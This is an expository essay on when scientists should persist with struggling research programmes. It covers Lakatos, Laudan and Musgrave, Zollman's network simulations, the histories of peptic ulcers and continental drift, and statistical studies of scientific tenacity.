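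In a paper published in 1976, which *Lakatos, Reason and History* quotes, Lakatos endorsed the idea that philosophers can write a law of rational appraisal to direct a lay jury. A jury's verdict normally has consequences, which counts against the view that he gave the standards and left their use to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no worked-out answer to Feyerabend's dilemma in Lakatos's surviving letters, although he had seen successive drafts of the argument over the last six years of his life. It calls the matter an open problem and names a 1976 paper by Musgrave as one attempt to solve it.

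### One record and three repairs

Philosophers have proposed several ways to draw usable advice from a programme's record. To compare them, consider an invented field with fifty researchers. Programme A had already solved fifty problems when its rival, B, began. The table gives their records over the next ten years. "Problems solved" includes any new predictions that observations confirmed.

| | A, years 1–5 | A, years 6–10 | B, years 1–5 | B, years 6–10 |
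|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| New predictions made | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| New predictions confirmed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Problems solved | 10 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

By Lakatos's tests, programme A was ahead in year 5 and programme B is ahead in year 10. A's members have spent the last five years fitting their theory to known facts, so A is degenerating. B has not yet replaced it, because A has solved many problems that B has not. A scientist working on A may therefore stay, provided she admits that the programme has predicted nothing new since year 5.

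A fixed time limit would have worked badly here. If the field had closed any programme that went five years without a confirmed prediction, it would have closed B in year 5, just before B's three successes, and A in year 10.

#### Musgrave's advice to the community

Musgrave proposed addressing the advice to the scientific community as a whole. On his view, the community should put more of its resources into progressive programmes than into degenerating ones, but no individual has to work on any particular programme. In Motterlini's dialogue, the character Lakatos similarly says that the community should devote most of its intellectual and economic resources to the progressive programme, and stresses that it should not devote all of them.

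In the invented field, B needs 26 of the 50 researchers to have a majority, so at least 16 people should move from A to B. The community can shrink A gradually as it goes longer without new predictions, and move people back if it recovers, so nobody has to decide when staying becomes irrational. This greatly weakens Feyerabend's objection.

The advice is vague, though. It does not settle whether A should keep 24 people or four, and using Kitcher's model to decide would require estimates that the table does not contain. It also gives no particular member of A a reason to leave. Someone who controls posts or grants will usually have to carry it out, so a foundation is a natural audience. A foundation would reduce A's budget if it followed Musgrave and end it if it followed Lakatos's remark.

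#### Laudan's rule

Laudan's rule applies to what he called research traditions, which are looser than Lakatos's programmes because they have no fixed hard core. Under this rule, scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is currently solving them fastest. The rule needs no time limit because scientists do not have to predict whether a tradition will recover and can pursue a different one when the rates change.

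By Laudan's criteria, scientists should accept A because it has solved 68 problems in all, while B has solved nine. They should also pursue A because it solved 1.6 problems a year over the last five years, while B solved 1.2. This is the opposite of Musgrave's advice because Laudan gave no extra credit for novel predictions and saw no great harm in ad hoc changes. A's eight recent solutions therefore count fully, even though they all concern facts already known.

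The verdict depends heavily on how one counts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem of the planets could count as one problem or eight. Similarly, if four of A's eight recent solutions applied the same adjustment to similar cases, they might count as one. A would then have solved five problems to B's six, and by Laudan's rule scientists should pursue B. Supporters of A and B would probably count differently, and each would find that the rule favoured their own side.

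A's higher rate may also be due only to its size. A solved 0.04 problems a year per researcher, and B solved 0.12. These figures are more relevant than the totals to deciding where one more person would be useful, although as averages they do not show what a newcomer would add. Under the rule, if problems are counted per researcher, scientists should accept A while pursuing B, the combination Laudan wanted them to be free to choose.

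#### What makes a theory worth pursuing

More recent philosophers have considered factors other than a programme's record. Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that a scientist can have good reasons to pursue a theory besides evidence that it is true, such as its being testable or suggesting new experiments. He calls these inquisitive reasons, because they concern what will help an inquiry succeed.

Suppose a new instrument will be ready in year 12, and only A's members have a method for analysing its data. This is a reason for some of them to continue, though it is not in the table. Without the instrument, A could have the same record and be a much worse choice. Fleisher's approach can therefore distinguish two programmes that Musgrave's advice and Laudan's rule would not. The disadvantage is that members of almost any programme can think of something that might soon help it, and a community still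 has to judge how strong each such reason is.

Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa, also in 2022, started from how people criticize research. They treat a line of research as a practice of asking and answering questions, with norms that its members can break. On this approach, a critic of A would examine the questions its members are asking. If no result could count against their answers, the critic could object in year 6 without waiting until year 10, and A's members could respond by proposing a test. A critic who found nothing wrong with the questions would have much less to say against A, despite its poor record.

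Jamie Shaw is more sceptical about judging promise in advance. In a 2021 paper on how Feyerabend's pluralism could guide funding, he argued that models such as those of Kitcher and Strevens overestimate how well anyone can predict the results of future research, and he outlined a system that distributes funding by lottery. In the invented field, if each researcher submits one proposal and every proposal enters the draw, A's members will on average receive 80 per cent of the grants. The lottery protects A from a premature verdict, but it also preserves the current split of researchers, in which B is small mainly because it is new.

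Musgrave and Shaw disagree most about how well a programme's recent record predicts its future. If programmes like A rarely recover, the community loses little by moving most of A's members to B, and the lottery wastes a lot of money. If such programmes often recover, or if their records mostly reflect how much support they have had, the lottery wastes much less money by ignoring the record.

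## Whether a community needs stubborn members

A foundation or a lottery can keep people working on a programme with a poor record, but stubborn members can keep it going without anyone arranging it. Popper and Kitcher both saw some use for such people. But a community may benefit from stubborn people only because they keep more than one theory under study. If so, it could get the same benefit from people who change their minds readily, as long as something else keeps some of them working on the weaker theory. Philosophers have studied this question mainly with computer simulations, many of them derived from a model by Kevin Zollman.

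### Zollman's model

Zollman (2007) adapted the model from two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It is easiest to picture as a group of doctors who can treat a disease in two ways and do not know how often either treatment works. In each round:

1. Each doctor gives 1,000 patients the treatment she thinks works more often.
2. She counts her successes and sees the counts of the colleagues she is connected to.
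3. She revises her estimates using all of these results.

In the fuller version that Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, presented, a doctor keeps two numbers for each treatment, α and β, which work like remembered successes and failures. Her estimate of the treatment's success rate is α/(α + β). After she sees s successes in n trials, it becomes

(α + s)/(α + β + n).

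Zollman drew the starting values at random between 0 and 4, so the doctors began with different opinions that a single batch of results could easily outweigh. He set the treatments' true success rates at 0.5 and 0.499. After 10,000 rounds he checked whether everyone was using the better treatment.

A community can fail to find the better treatment because it learns about a treatment only when someone uses it. Suppose a doctor working alone expects treatment A to succeed in 25 per cent of cases and treatment B in 75 per cent, when the true figures are 80 and 75. She uses B, finds that it works about as well as she expected, and never discovers that A is better. Feyerabend's objection to the autonomy principle is therefore built into Zollman's model.

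Zollman compared three networks. In a cycle, each doctor sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle with one extra doctor in the middle who is connected to everyone. In a complete network, every doctor sees everyone's results. Doctors in the cycle ended up on the better treatment most often, and those in the complete network least often. He also tried every possible network of up to six doctors. Those with more connections were less reliable on average but faster, which he described as a trade-off between speed and reliability.

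Misleading results are common when the treatments are this similar. If one doctor gave the better treatment to 1,000 patients and another gave the worse one to 1,000, the worse treatment would come out ahead about 47 per cent of the time. In a complete network, a few unlucky rounds for the better treatment can lead everyone to drop it, and then no new evidence in its favour can appear. In a cycle, each doctor's unlucky results reach only two others, so someone will probably keep using the better treatment until its results improve.

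Zollman then made the doctors stubborn by letting α and β start much higher. A doctor who starts with α = β = 2 and sees 530 successes in 1,000 trials raises her estimate from 0.5 to 0.53. If she starts with α = β = 2,000, the same results raise it only to 0.506. When the upper limit on the starting values was 1,000, the cycle was still the most reliable of three seven-person networks. At a limit of about 3,000 the three did almost equally well, and at higher limits the complete network was the best. Its members no longer gave up a treatment after a few bad rounds, and they could all see the evidence that would eventually show which treatment was better.

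When members held strong beliefs, many communities in the cycle network still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, because their members were hard to persuade and saw little evidence. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, a period in which it explores several options before it settles on one. Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, note that the poor result depends on when Zollman stopped the simulation. If it runs for long enough, communities with strong beliefs reach the better treatment in all three networks. In this model, stubbornness combined with poor communication therefore causes a long delay but doesn't prevent communities from reaching the better treatment.

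Zollman's stubborn doctors are reasonable in that they take account of every result they see. They differ from the others only in starting with beliefs as firm as if they remembered several thousand patients. A scientist who ignored unwelcome evidence would be a different case. In their review of this literature, Wu and O'Connor cite work by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which permanently biased agents can prevent a group from ever agreeing.

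The model also makes stubborn belief look more necessary than it may be. Zollman's doctors always use the treatment they currently think is better, so both treatments stay in use only if doctors disagree about them. He argued for this assumption on the grounds that careers reward current success and that a selfish scientist would rather let colleagues test the option that looks worse. But scientists who separate accepting a theory from pursuing it could keep both theories under study without disagreeing.

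### Where less communication helps

Zollman claimed that the cycle does better than the complete network whatever the difference between the success rates. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested this on the 2007 version of his model, in which every agent knows that the old treatment works half the time and has to find out whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. They varied the new treatment's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the number of agents from 4 to 100, and the number of patients per round, and ran each setting at least 10,000 times.

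With ten agents and 1,000 patients each per round, the cycle's advantage was less than 2 percentage points when the better treatment worked in 51 per cent of cases, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent. An ordinary comparison of two treatments gives an idea of how hard the original problem was. For the expected difference to be twice its standard error, each treatment must be given to about two million patients if they work in 50 and 50.1 per cent of cases, but only about 3,200 if they work in 50 and 52.5 per cent.

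Larger communities also gained little accuracy from the cycle network. With 100 agents and the original 0.1-point difference, the cycle reached the right answer in every run and the complete network in 99.12 per cent of them. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, about a hundred times as long as the complete network's 20.

Less communication helps mainly in small communities that collect little data and are comparing theories that are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to advise researchers to share less data exactly when data is scarce. They think a better remedy would be to have stubborn or exploratory researchers, or to require more data before confirming or rejecting a theory. Everyone could then use all the evidence without giving up a good theory too early.

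Where the cycle has a clear advantage, a mistake may also do very little harm. A community that settles on the treatment with a success rate of 0.499 fails one extra patient in a thousand. Choosing the wrong theory would be more worrying if the two theories produced similar results now but had very different prospects. Zollman's model rules this out because its success rates are fixed, although the historical case he used to motivate it seems to be of this kind.

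### The peptic ulcer case

Since about 1875 researchers had suggested both stomach acid and bacteria as causes of peptic ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in stomach tissue from more than a thousand people, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacterium well. On the usual account, his study led researchers to abandon the bacterial hypothesis for decades. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach in 1979, and his colleague Barry Marshall later swallowed some, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two men received a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that *Helicobacter pylori* is the main cause of the disease.

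Zollman thinks each researcher acted reasonably in trusting a large and careful study. But he thinks the field might have done better if fewer people had read Palmer's paper, or if more of them had been too committed to the bacterial hypothesis to believe it. He warns that combining the two would have been just as bad.

John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, was one such stubborn member. He began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, by all reports very successfully. He could not get his results published, and the Greek authorities would not accept the treatment and eventually fined him for continuing. His persistence may have helped his patients but did little for the research community, which hardly heard of his results. In Zollman's model, by contrast, a stubborn doctor's neighbours always see her results and take them at face value.

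The usual account of Palmer's influence is probably wrong, because the bacterial hypothesis seems to have been largely abandoned before his study. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the preceding decade, 1943 to 1953. Of the 162 papers they analysed, 145 contained the string "acid", but only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those merely listed them among other factors.

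Radomski and colleagues suggest several reasons why researchers lost interest in a bacterial cause of ulcers. Other laboratories had failed to reproduce early claims about particular bacteria. Surgeons could treat ulcers by cutting the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion. Many doctors blamed stress or personality, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. By 1950 some researchers were weighing several contributing causes, whereas the agents in the model choose between two hypotheses.

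Their search covered only English-language papers in one database, and they could not obtain about a tenth of the papers it found. But the gap between the number of papers on acid and the number on bacteria is so large that a few missing papers would hardly change the conclusion for English-language research. They also doubt the mechanism, because wide circulation exposes a mistake to more critics. Freedberg and Barron had already warned about the stain, and Palmer cited their paper. If many people had been working on bacteria in 1954, one of them should have noticed the problem.

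### A model closer to the history

Before the new historical study appeared, Frey and Šešelja had argued that wide sharing of results was an unlikely explanation of the ulcer case. They changed Zollman's model in several ways. The success rates of the two theories still begin at 0.5 and 0.499, but the better theory's rate gradually rises towards 1 and the worse theory's falls towards 0. They chose this because antibiotics now cure about 90 per cent of ulcer patients and antacids fewer than 30 per cent. Every community eventually finds the better theory in this version, so Frey and Šešelja measured how long it takes.

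They also made the scientists more cautious. In some simulations, a scientist changes theories only after the rival has looked better for ten rounds. In others, she treats the theories as equally good unless the rival's estimated success rate is at least 0.1 higher. With communities of 4 to 11 scientists and 10,000 runs per scenario, either kind of caution removed the cycle's speed advantage, and sometimes the complete network was faster.

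To compare the model with the history, Frey and Šešelja assumed that research on ulcers lasted at least 90 years and that everyone worked on acid for about 30 of them. They then looked for runs in which the community agreed on the worse theory at some point, but for less than a third of the run. These made up about 7 per cent of runs with a cycle network (21,705 of 309,932) and 0.6 per cent of runs with a complete network (1,802 of 310,010). Communities with a complete network usually agreed too early to match the history. Frey and Šešelja concluded that wide sharing was probably not to blame and that a lack of caution or of critical discussion was a more likely cause.

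This comparison relies on dates that Radomski and colleagues later questioned. If researchers had largely given up on bacteria by 1943, they spent about forty years on the wrong theory rather than thirty, and the period of real competition was shorter. Frey and Šešelja would then have to select different runs, and complete networks might fit better. Their result is still a good reason to doubt Zollman's explanation if we accept his version of the history.

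Rosenstock and colleagues think such simplified models can direct attention to something that might happen in real communities, even if nobody knows whether it does. Frey and Šešelja reply that a mere possibility can be worthless. They borrow an example from the economist Paul Pfleiderer, in which a model of drinking that leaves out liver disease, accidents and lost jobs implies that people should drink all day. They argue that to learn about real science from a model, we have to check that its result holds when we change the numbers and the unrealistic assumptions, and then fit the model to an actual case.

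Zollman's finding about sparse networks does poorly on these checks. His more general point, that a community needs transient diversity, does better, because Rosenstock and colleagues found that this was true in every version they considered. The explanation is simple and doesn't depend on particular numbers. If evidence about a theory comes only from people who work on it, a community that stops working on it too soon cannot discover its mistake.

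Experiments with people give mixed results on whether more communication helps a group. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, describe one by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, in which groups of six developed a technology by building on earlier steps. Groups whose members could all see one another's innovations never found the most advanced technologies. Groups divided into partly separated teams were much more likely to find them, because the teams followed different paths and later combined their results. But Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that problem-solving groups generally did worse when their members had fewer connections. The effect of communication therefore seems to depend a good deal on the task, and neither experiment tested whether a group needs stubborn members.

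### Diversity without stubborn belief

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many arrangements that improve a group's solutions do so by increasing the variety of solutions while the group is still deciding. These arrangements include sparse networks, errors in passing on information and people's reluctance to change what they are doing. If this is right, stubborn belief is only one of several ways to get the benefit, and a community can choose among them by comparing their drawbacks.

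Frey and Šešelja's ten-round rule is one of the milder forms of stubbornness. A scientist who follows it adjusts her beliefs to the evidence at every step but is slow to change what she works on. She may come to believe that the rival theory is better and still work on her own theory for some time. She has good reasons to do so if the evidence is thin, or if changing programmes means buying new equipment and learning new methods.

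People can also explore deliberately. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman simulated agents who usually choose the option that has yielded the most so far, but try the other with a fixed probability. One option always yields nothing, and the other yields 1 on average with a standard deviation of 9, so it often looks worse than it is. Rosenstock and colleagues reran this model with eight agents. With a 5 per cent chance of exploring, the cycle did better, as in Zollman's original model. With a 35 per cent chance, the complete network did better, because agents who explore enough by themselves have no reason to limit what they share. The difference between the networks again shrank when the better option was easier to recognize.

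Everyone learns from the results of exploration, but only the explorer spends time on the option that looks worse, so each scientist has a reason to leave the job to others. Kummerfeld and Zollman therefore think scientists will explore too little unless funding bodies or prizes encourage them. A stubborn scientist needs no such encouragement because she thinks she is working on the better theory. This is an advantage of stubbornness, but a community that relies on it has no control over how many people are stubborn or which theories they choose.

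A related debate concerns what scientists should do when equally competent colleagues disagree with them. They can conciliate, which means moving their opinions towards their colleagues', or remain steadfast. In 2010 the philosopher Igor Douven compared the two policies in a model where each agent has an opinion about the value of some quantity and receives noisy measurements of it. In each round,

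new opinion = a × (average opinion of peers) + (1 − a) × (true value + noise).

The average includes the agent's own opinion. Douven's steadfast agents listen to nobody else and have a = 0.5. His conciliators average their opinions with those within 0.1 of their own and have a = 0.9. He found that the steadfast agents get moderately close to the truth quickly, while the conciliators take longer but end up closer.

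The difference in speed comes mostly from the choice of a. If we ignore the noise, a steadfast agent halves her distance from the truth in every round, because half the weight is on the new measurement, while a conciliating group closes only about a tenth of the distance. But an agent who ignored everyone else and gave 90 per cent of the weight to her previous opinion would be just as slow. So in this model, agents who give little weight to new evidence learn slowly, whether or not they listen to their colleagues.

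Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, in *The Mix Matters*, also think Douven's values of *a* are poorly motivated. Their larger complaint is that he did not separate what scientists believe from what they work on. They extended Zollman's model so that agents share first their data and then their confidence in each hypothesis. The agents can respond by conciliating or remaining steadfast. Separately, the agents follow one of several rules for choosing which hypothesis to test next.

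Steadfast groups did better than conciliating ones when scientists always tested the hypothesis they thought most likely to succeed, but conciliating did the group no harm when scientists explored other hypotheses. This is the most direct evidence so far that steadfast belief is valuable mainly because it keeps people working on different hypotheses. However, it comes from a model in the same family as Zollman's, which shares many of his simplifications, such as two or more ready-made hypotheses and results that everyone reports honestly.

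Santana (2019), in *Let's not agree to disagree*, reached a similar conclusion about stubbornness in a stronger sense, an unwillingness to change one's position even when the evidence is against it. He used existing models, recent empirical research and a new simulation to argue that a community can get at least part of the resulting disagreement and diversity in ways with fewer drawbacks. He also found that stubbornness, if it is valuable to science at all, still involves a willingness to change one's mind. Priestley came somewhat close to this description when he gave up parts of his phlogiston theory while continuing to defend the rest.

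### What a community could arrange

Simulations have found so many sources of useful diversity that producing it is not enough to recommend a trait or practice. Wu and O'Connor list mild confirmation bias, distrust between groups, companies that keep their results secret and even the unjust neglect of some scientists' testimony. Each slows the spread of evidence or of agreement, so the community explores for longer. In Wu's model of industrial secrecy, a small group of company scientists reads everyone else's results and publishes none of its own. The other scientists have less evidence and keep exploring, but only the company scientists learn from all the results and become more accurate.

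Diversity also has drawbacks that grow with time. While doctors explore, some patients get the worse treatment, and a field's money and working hours are limited. In the mathematical theory of such choices, a person facing several uncertain options does well to explore a good deal at first and less as evidence accumulates. Stubbornness does not follow this schedule, because how quickly strong beliefs weaken as evidence arrives depends on how strong they happened to be at the start, not on how much exploration the problem needs.

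Wu and O'Connor therefore prefer measures that someone can adjust. Funding bodies could coordinate research topics so that enough people work on promising alternatives. Governments could require companies to share their research, and the community could promote work by scholars it tends to ignore. These measures all leave scientists free to believe what the evidence supports and to share their findings with one another.

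A funding body can keep an abandoned theory alive only if it is willing to pay for work that its advisers expect to fail. If it relies on experts who have given up on the theory, it will probably stop supporting it when everyone else does. Lykoudis would have struggled to get a grant from gastroenterologists in 1958. A researcher with a salary or a clinic of her own can continue without the experts' approval. Stubborn members are therefore most useful to a community whose institutions do not support doubtful programmes, provided that other people can see and check their results.

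## What the historical and statistical record shows

A scientific community benefits from stubborn members only if some of the theories they keep alive prove worth keeping. Simulations cannot show how often that happens, because modellers choose the theories' success rates. Historians can find out what became of particular scientists who held out, and since the 1970s other researchers have followed large groups of scientists to see who persists and how this affects their careers and fields.

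### Continental drift

Continental drift is the strongest historical case for holdouts. In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. The coasts of South America and Africa fit together, and he found many other matches across the Atlantic. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could hardly have swum an ocean, have been found only in southern Africa and South America. Glaciers had left scratches of about the same age in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia.

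Most geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had later sunk. Wegener replied that continents float higher than the ocean floor because their rock is lighter, so a land bridge could not simply sink. This was a good objection to the accepted view, but his own theory needed a force that could move a continent. He suggested the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon and a force from the Earth's rotation that pushes continents towards the equator. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that both were far too weak, and that a tidal force strong enough to move the continents would stop the Earth rotating within a year. Wegener also relied on measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving away from Europe by metres a year, when the true rate is about two centimetres a year.

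Jeffreys had refuted Wegener's auxiliary assumptions about the forces that move continents, and many geophysicists treated this as a refutation of drift. In 1928 Arthur Holmes, a British geologist, suggested a better mechanism, in which radioactive heat keeps the rock beneath the continents slowly circulating and the currents carry the continents along. Nobody could test this at the time. Naomi Oreskes argues in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that American geologists rejected the theory more because it conflicted with their ideas about how to do geology than because it lacked a mechanism. She says, for example, that they distrusted anyone who argued for one grand hypothesis instead of weighing several.

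By the time Wegener died in Greenland in 1930, the South African geologist Alexander du Toit, whose persistence Kitcher admired, had spent several months in South America comparing its rocks with those at home. He found that some formations near the Atlantic coast were more like those on the opposite shore than like their own continuation inland. In *Our Wandering Continents* (1937) he replaced Wegener's single landmass with a northern and a southern one. From 1927 to 1941 he worked for the diamond company De Beers, so his living did not depend on geologists who thought drift impossible.

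New evidence came in the 1950s from the magnetism of rocks. Lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the angle I between that direction and the horizontal depends on the latitude λ:

tan I = 2 tan λ.

Lava that cools at 19 degrees north, the latitude of Mumbai, should have a magnetization that points about 35 degrees downwards. In Indian lavas about 65 million years old, the magnetization points upwards, at an angle that corresponds to roughly 30 degrees south. Either India had moved thousands of kilometres or the Earth's magnetic poles had. Comparing several continents helped to decide between these explanations, because no single path of the poles fitted all of them unless the continents had moved relative to one another.

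Most geologists changed their minds only after evidence from the ocean floor. In 1962 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new floor forms at ridges in mid-ocean and spreads outwards. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, saw that this could be tested, because the Earth's field reverses from time to time. If the floor moves away from a ridge at speed v, and the field keeps one direction for a time t, each side of the ridge should have a magnetized strip of width

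v × t.

Geologists then dated the last magnetic reversal to 700,000 years ago, so seafloor spreading at 4.5 centimetres a year, for example, would have produced a strip about 32 kilometres wide. In 1966 a survey across a ridge in the South Pacific found strips of the expected widths, in patterns that almost mirrored each other on the two sides. Within about two years geophysicists had built the theory of plate tectonics, and most of the profession accepted it.

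### How much the holdouts contributed

The evidence that settled the debate over continental drift came largely from ships and instruments that navies had paid for, not from du Toit and the other holdouts. Several of the scientists who interpreted it had earlier rejected drift. Keith Runcorn, who led much of the work on rock magnetism, at first explained his results by movements of the poles alone. The Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson opposed drift until about 1960 and then became one of the main architects of plate tectonics.

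The holdouts did supply a hypothesis for others to test. Edward Irving, then a student at Cambridge, began measuring Indian rocks in 1951 because Wegener had claimed that India had moved north. The magnetic strips are also a case of the kind Feyerabend described, because they became evidence only when someone considered that the sea floor might move. Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff had mapped them off the west coast of North America and published the map in 1961, but could not explain them.

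Geophysicists would probably have reached plate tectonics without du Toit, since the magnetic stripes on the sea floor are very hard to explain in any other way. His persistence may have brought the theory forward by some years, and it left a large body of geological comparisons that geologists could use at once to support it. That contribution was real, but much smaller than the popular story of the lone geologist who was right all along suggests. Little of the burden fell on the profession. Du Toit bore most of it himself, spending years on a theory for which he was ridiculed abroad, and he died in 1948, before the new evidence appeared.

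### The holdouts nobody remembers

People who defend holdouts usually mention Wegener and du Toit, or the doctors who blamed bacteria for ulcers. These examples say little about how often persistence pays, because people remember a holdout mainly when he turns out to have been right. Suppose 200 scientists stay with abandoned theories and later evidence vindicates 5 per cent of them. If historians remember 80 per cent of the vindicated and 5 per cent of the others, the number they remember is

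0.8 × 10 + 0.05 × 190 = 8 + 9.5 = 17.5.

Suppose only one in twenty holdouts was right, but people remember those who were right far better than those who were wrong. Nearly half the remembered holdouts could then have been right. Any large difference of this kind in how well people remember the two groups makes holdouts seem right more often than they were. There is also a smaller bias in the other direction, because some abandoned theories may have been correct and nobody knows it because everyone gave up on them.

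The French physicist René Blondlot is remembered for a mistaken discovery. In 1903, at the University of Nancy, he announced a new kind of radiation that slightly brightened a small electric spark. He named it N-rays after the city. Observers had to judge the brightness by eye in a dark room. Dozens of scientists, most of them French, reported seeing the effect, but others could not. In about three years, the two sides published some 300 papers on it. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed a prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. Blondlot continued to read off the positions of the lines.

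Wood published what he had done, and most physicists lost interest, but Blondlot did not. A French magazine proposed a test in which he would identify which of several sealed boxes contained a source of the rays. He declined in 1906, replying that the phenomena were too delicate for such a simple experiment and that people should form their own opinions. By contrast, the German phlogistonists had let an opponent test samples of their own calx.

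Someone in the 1930s could have told du Toit's case from Blondlot's without knowing how either would turn out. Geologists who rejected continental drift could see the same rocks and fossils as du Toit, but disagreed with him about what explained them. Only people who already believed in N-rays could reliably detect them, and Blondlot would not take a test he could fail. A community that tolerates holdouts can reasonably ask whether they offer something others can check.

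This would not have settled every case. The Australian geologist Samuel Warren Carey defended drift through the 1940s and 1950s, when few others did, and taught it to his students. He then concluded that the continents had moved apart because the Earth was expanding, and he defended that theory until his death in 2002. Jeffreys rejected moving continents in the 1920s, when he had good reasons, and still rejected them when he died in 1989. Both were able scientists who published their arguments for anyone to check, and their stubbornness served them well early in their careers but badly later.

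### Age and resistance

A statistical study can avoid the selection problem if it picks its scientists without regard to who proved right. One of the earliest such studies, *Planck's Principle* by David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978), tested the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths win because their opponents eventually die. It examined whether and when 67 British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. About three quarters had done so by 1869. The holdouts were older on average, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation, and older scientists who changed their minds did so about as quickly as younger ones.

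Later studies of other theories also found that age matters little. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, report that senior scientists accepted plate tectonics sooner than their juniors, perhaps because they had less to lose. Age seems to matter more for trying out new ideas than for accepting a well-supported one. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were also more likely to do so.

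Hull and colleagues' result is only indirectly relevant to the community's interest. If resistance came mainly from old age, a field would lose its holdouts predictably as they retired, but this apparently does not happen. The study cannot show whether resisting benefited the scientists or their field. Its sample is small and limited to people prominent enough to have left a recorded opinion. Hull and colleagues also counted scientists as accepting evolution even if they rejected natural selection, Darwin's explanation of it, as many did.

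### When a leading scientist dies

Planck's remark could still be true of ordinary research, where no overwhelming new theory forces anyone to change sides. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 12,935 elite researchers using criteria such as funding, citations and prizes. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61.

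Azoulay and colleagues took each paper that one of these stars had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and used an algorithm to find the other papers closest to it in subject. They counted each such set of papers as a subfield. They then compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive, and measured how the number of papers changed after the death. This difference-in-differences design removes changes that affected both groups alike.

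The star's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent less in the subfield than they would otherwise have, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the total rose by about 5 per cent, which could be due to chance. The change in quality was larger. Papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1 per cent for citations increased by about 38 per cent, while those in the bottom quarter did not increase. Most of the growth came from papers that did not cite the star's work, and the newcomers tended to come from other fields.

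Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a leader. After a star's death, close collaborators could still slow the entry of newcomers, particularly where they had positions of influence over funding or publication. Azoulay and colleagues conclude in the abstract of the working paper that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

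This is the best evidence that one person's tenacity can harm others, and it bears on the community's interest. But the stars, unlike du Toit, led their subfields, and a leader who stays with an approach can discourage other people from trying alternatives. A holdout whom most colleagues ignore has little power to do so, and the same stubbornness can therefore do much less harm.

Azoulay and colleagues excluded the star's own papers from the totals so that the death would not automatically reduce output. The results therefore omit whatever the star would have gone on to discover. They also don't show what the newcomers' old fields lost when the newcomers left. One would need both figures to conclude that stars stay too long. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the findings to fields with very different patterns of collaboration, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very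 small, or particle physics, where they are very large.

### What scientists gain by taking risks

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, a 2013 preprint of an article published in 2015, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans measured Kuhn's essential tension using about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts. They built a network linking chemicals that appear in the same article, and classified new work by whether its links were already in the network. From 1983 to 2008, about 86 per cent of the links repeated known ones, 12 per cent were new links between known chemicals, and fewer than 2 per cent involved a new chemical.

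They then asked whether the riskier work pays. If a scientist wants as many citations as possible, she should compare each kind of project by

chance of publication × average citations if published.

The averages below cover articles from 1983 to 2002. The last column shows how likely a riskier project must be to succeed, compared with a repeat project, for the two to be equally attractive.

| Project | Average citations | Break-even chance of success, relative to a repeat project |
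|---|---|---|
| Repeat: only known links | 8.38 | 100% |
| New: at least one new link between known chemicals | 11.00 | 76% |
| Jump: at least one new chemical | 12.90 | 65% |

Foster and colleagues thought that a project with a new chemical is probably more than 35 per cent less likely to succeed than a repeat project. If they are right, a scientist who cares about citations would usually serve their own interest by choosing repeat work. But this conclusion depends on how often risky projects fail, which is a guess because the data contain only published articles.

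They also found that winners of 137 different prizes had introduced new chemicals and new links more often than other scientists, and suggested that scientists take as many risks as they do because they hope for such recognition. Scientists may think this way, but the finding has the same selection problem as the evidence about holdouts. It does not show that taking risks is a good way to win a prize, because the list of winners leaves out scientists who took the same risks and failed.

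A companion paper examined the community's interest by counting how many experiments a field needs to uncover new knowledge. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) reports that the researchers tested thousands of strategies on a supercomputer. The efficient strategies involved more risk as a field matured, because the easy discoveries near well-known molecules had run out. Real biomedical research had instead become more conservative. Individual scientists may be making sensible choices that slow their field down, which is the divergence between individual and community interests that Kitcher described.

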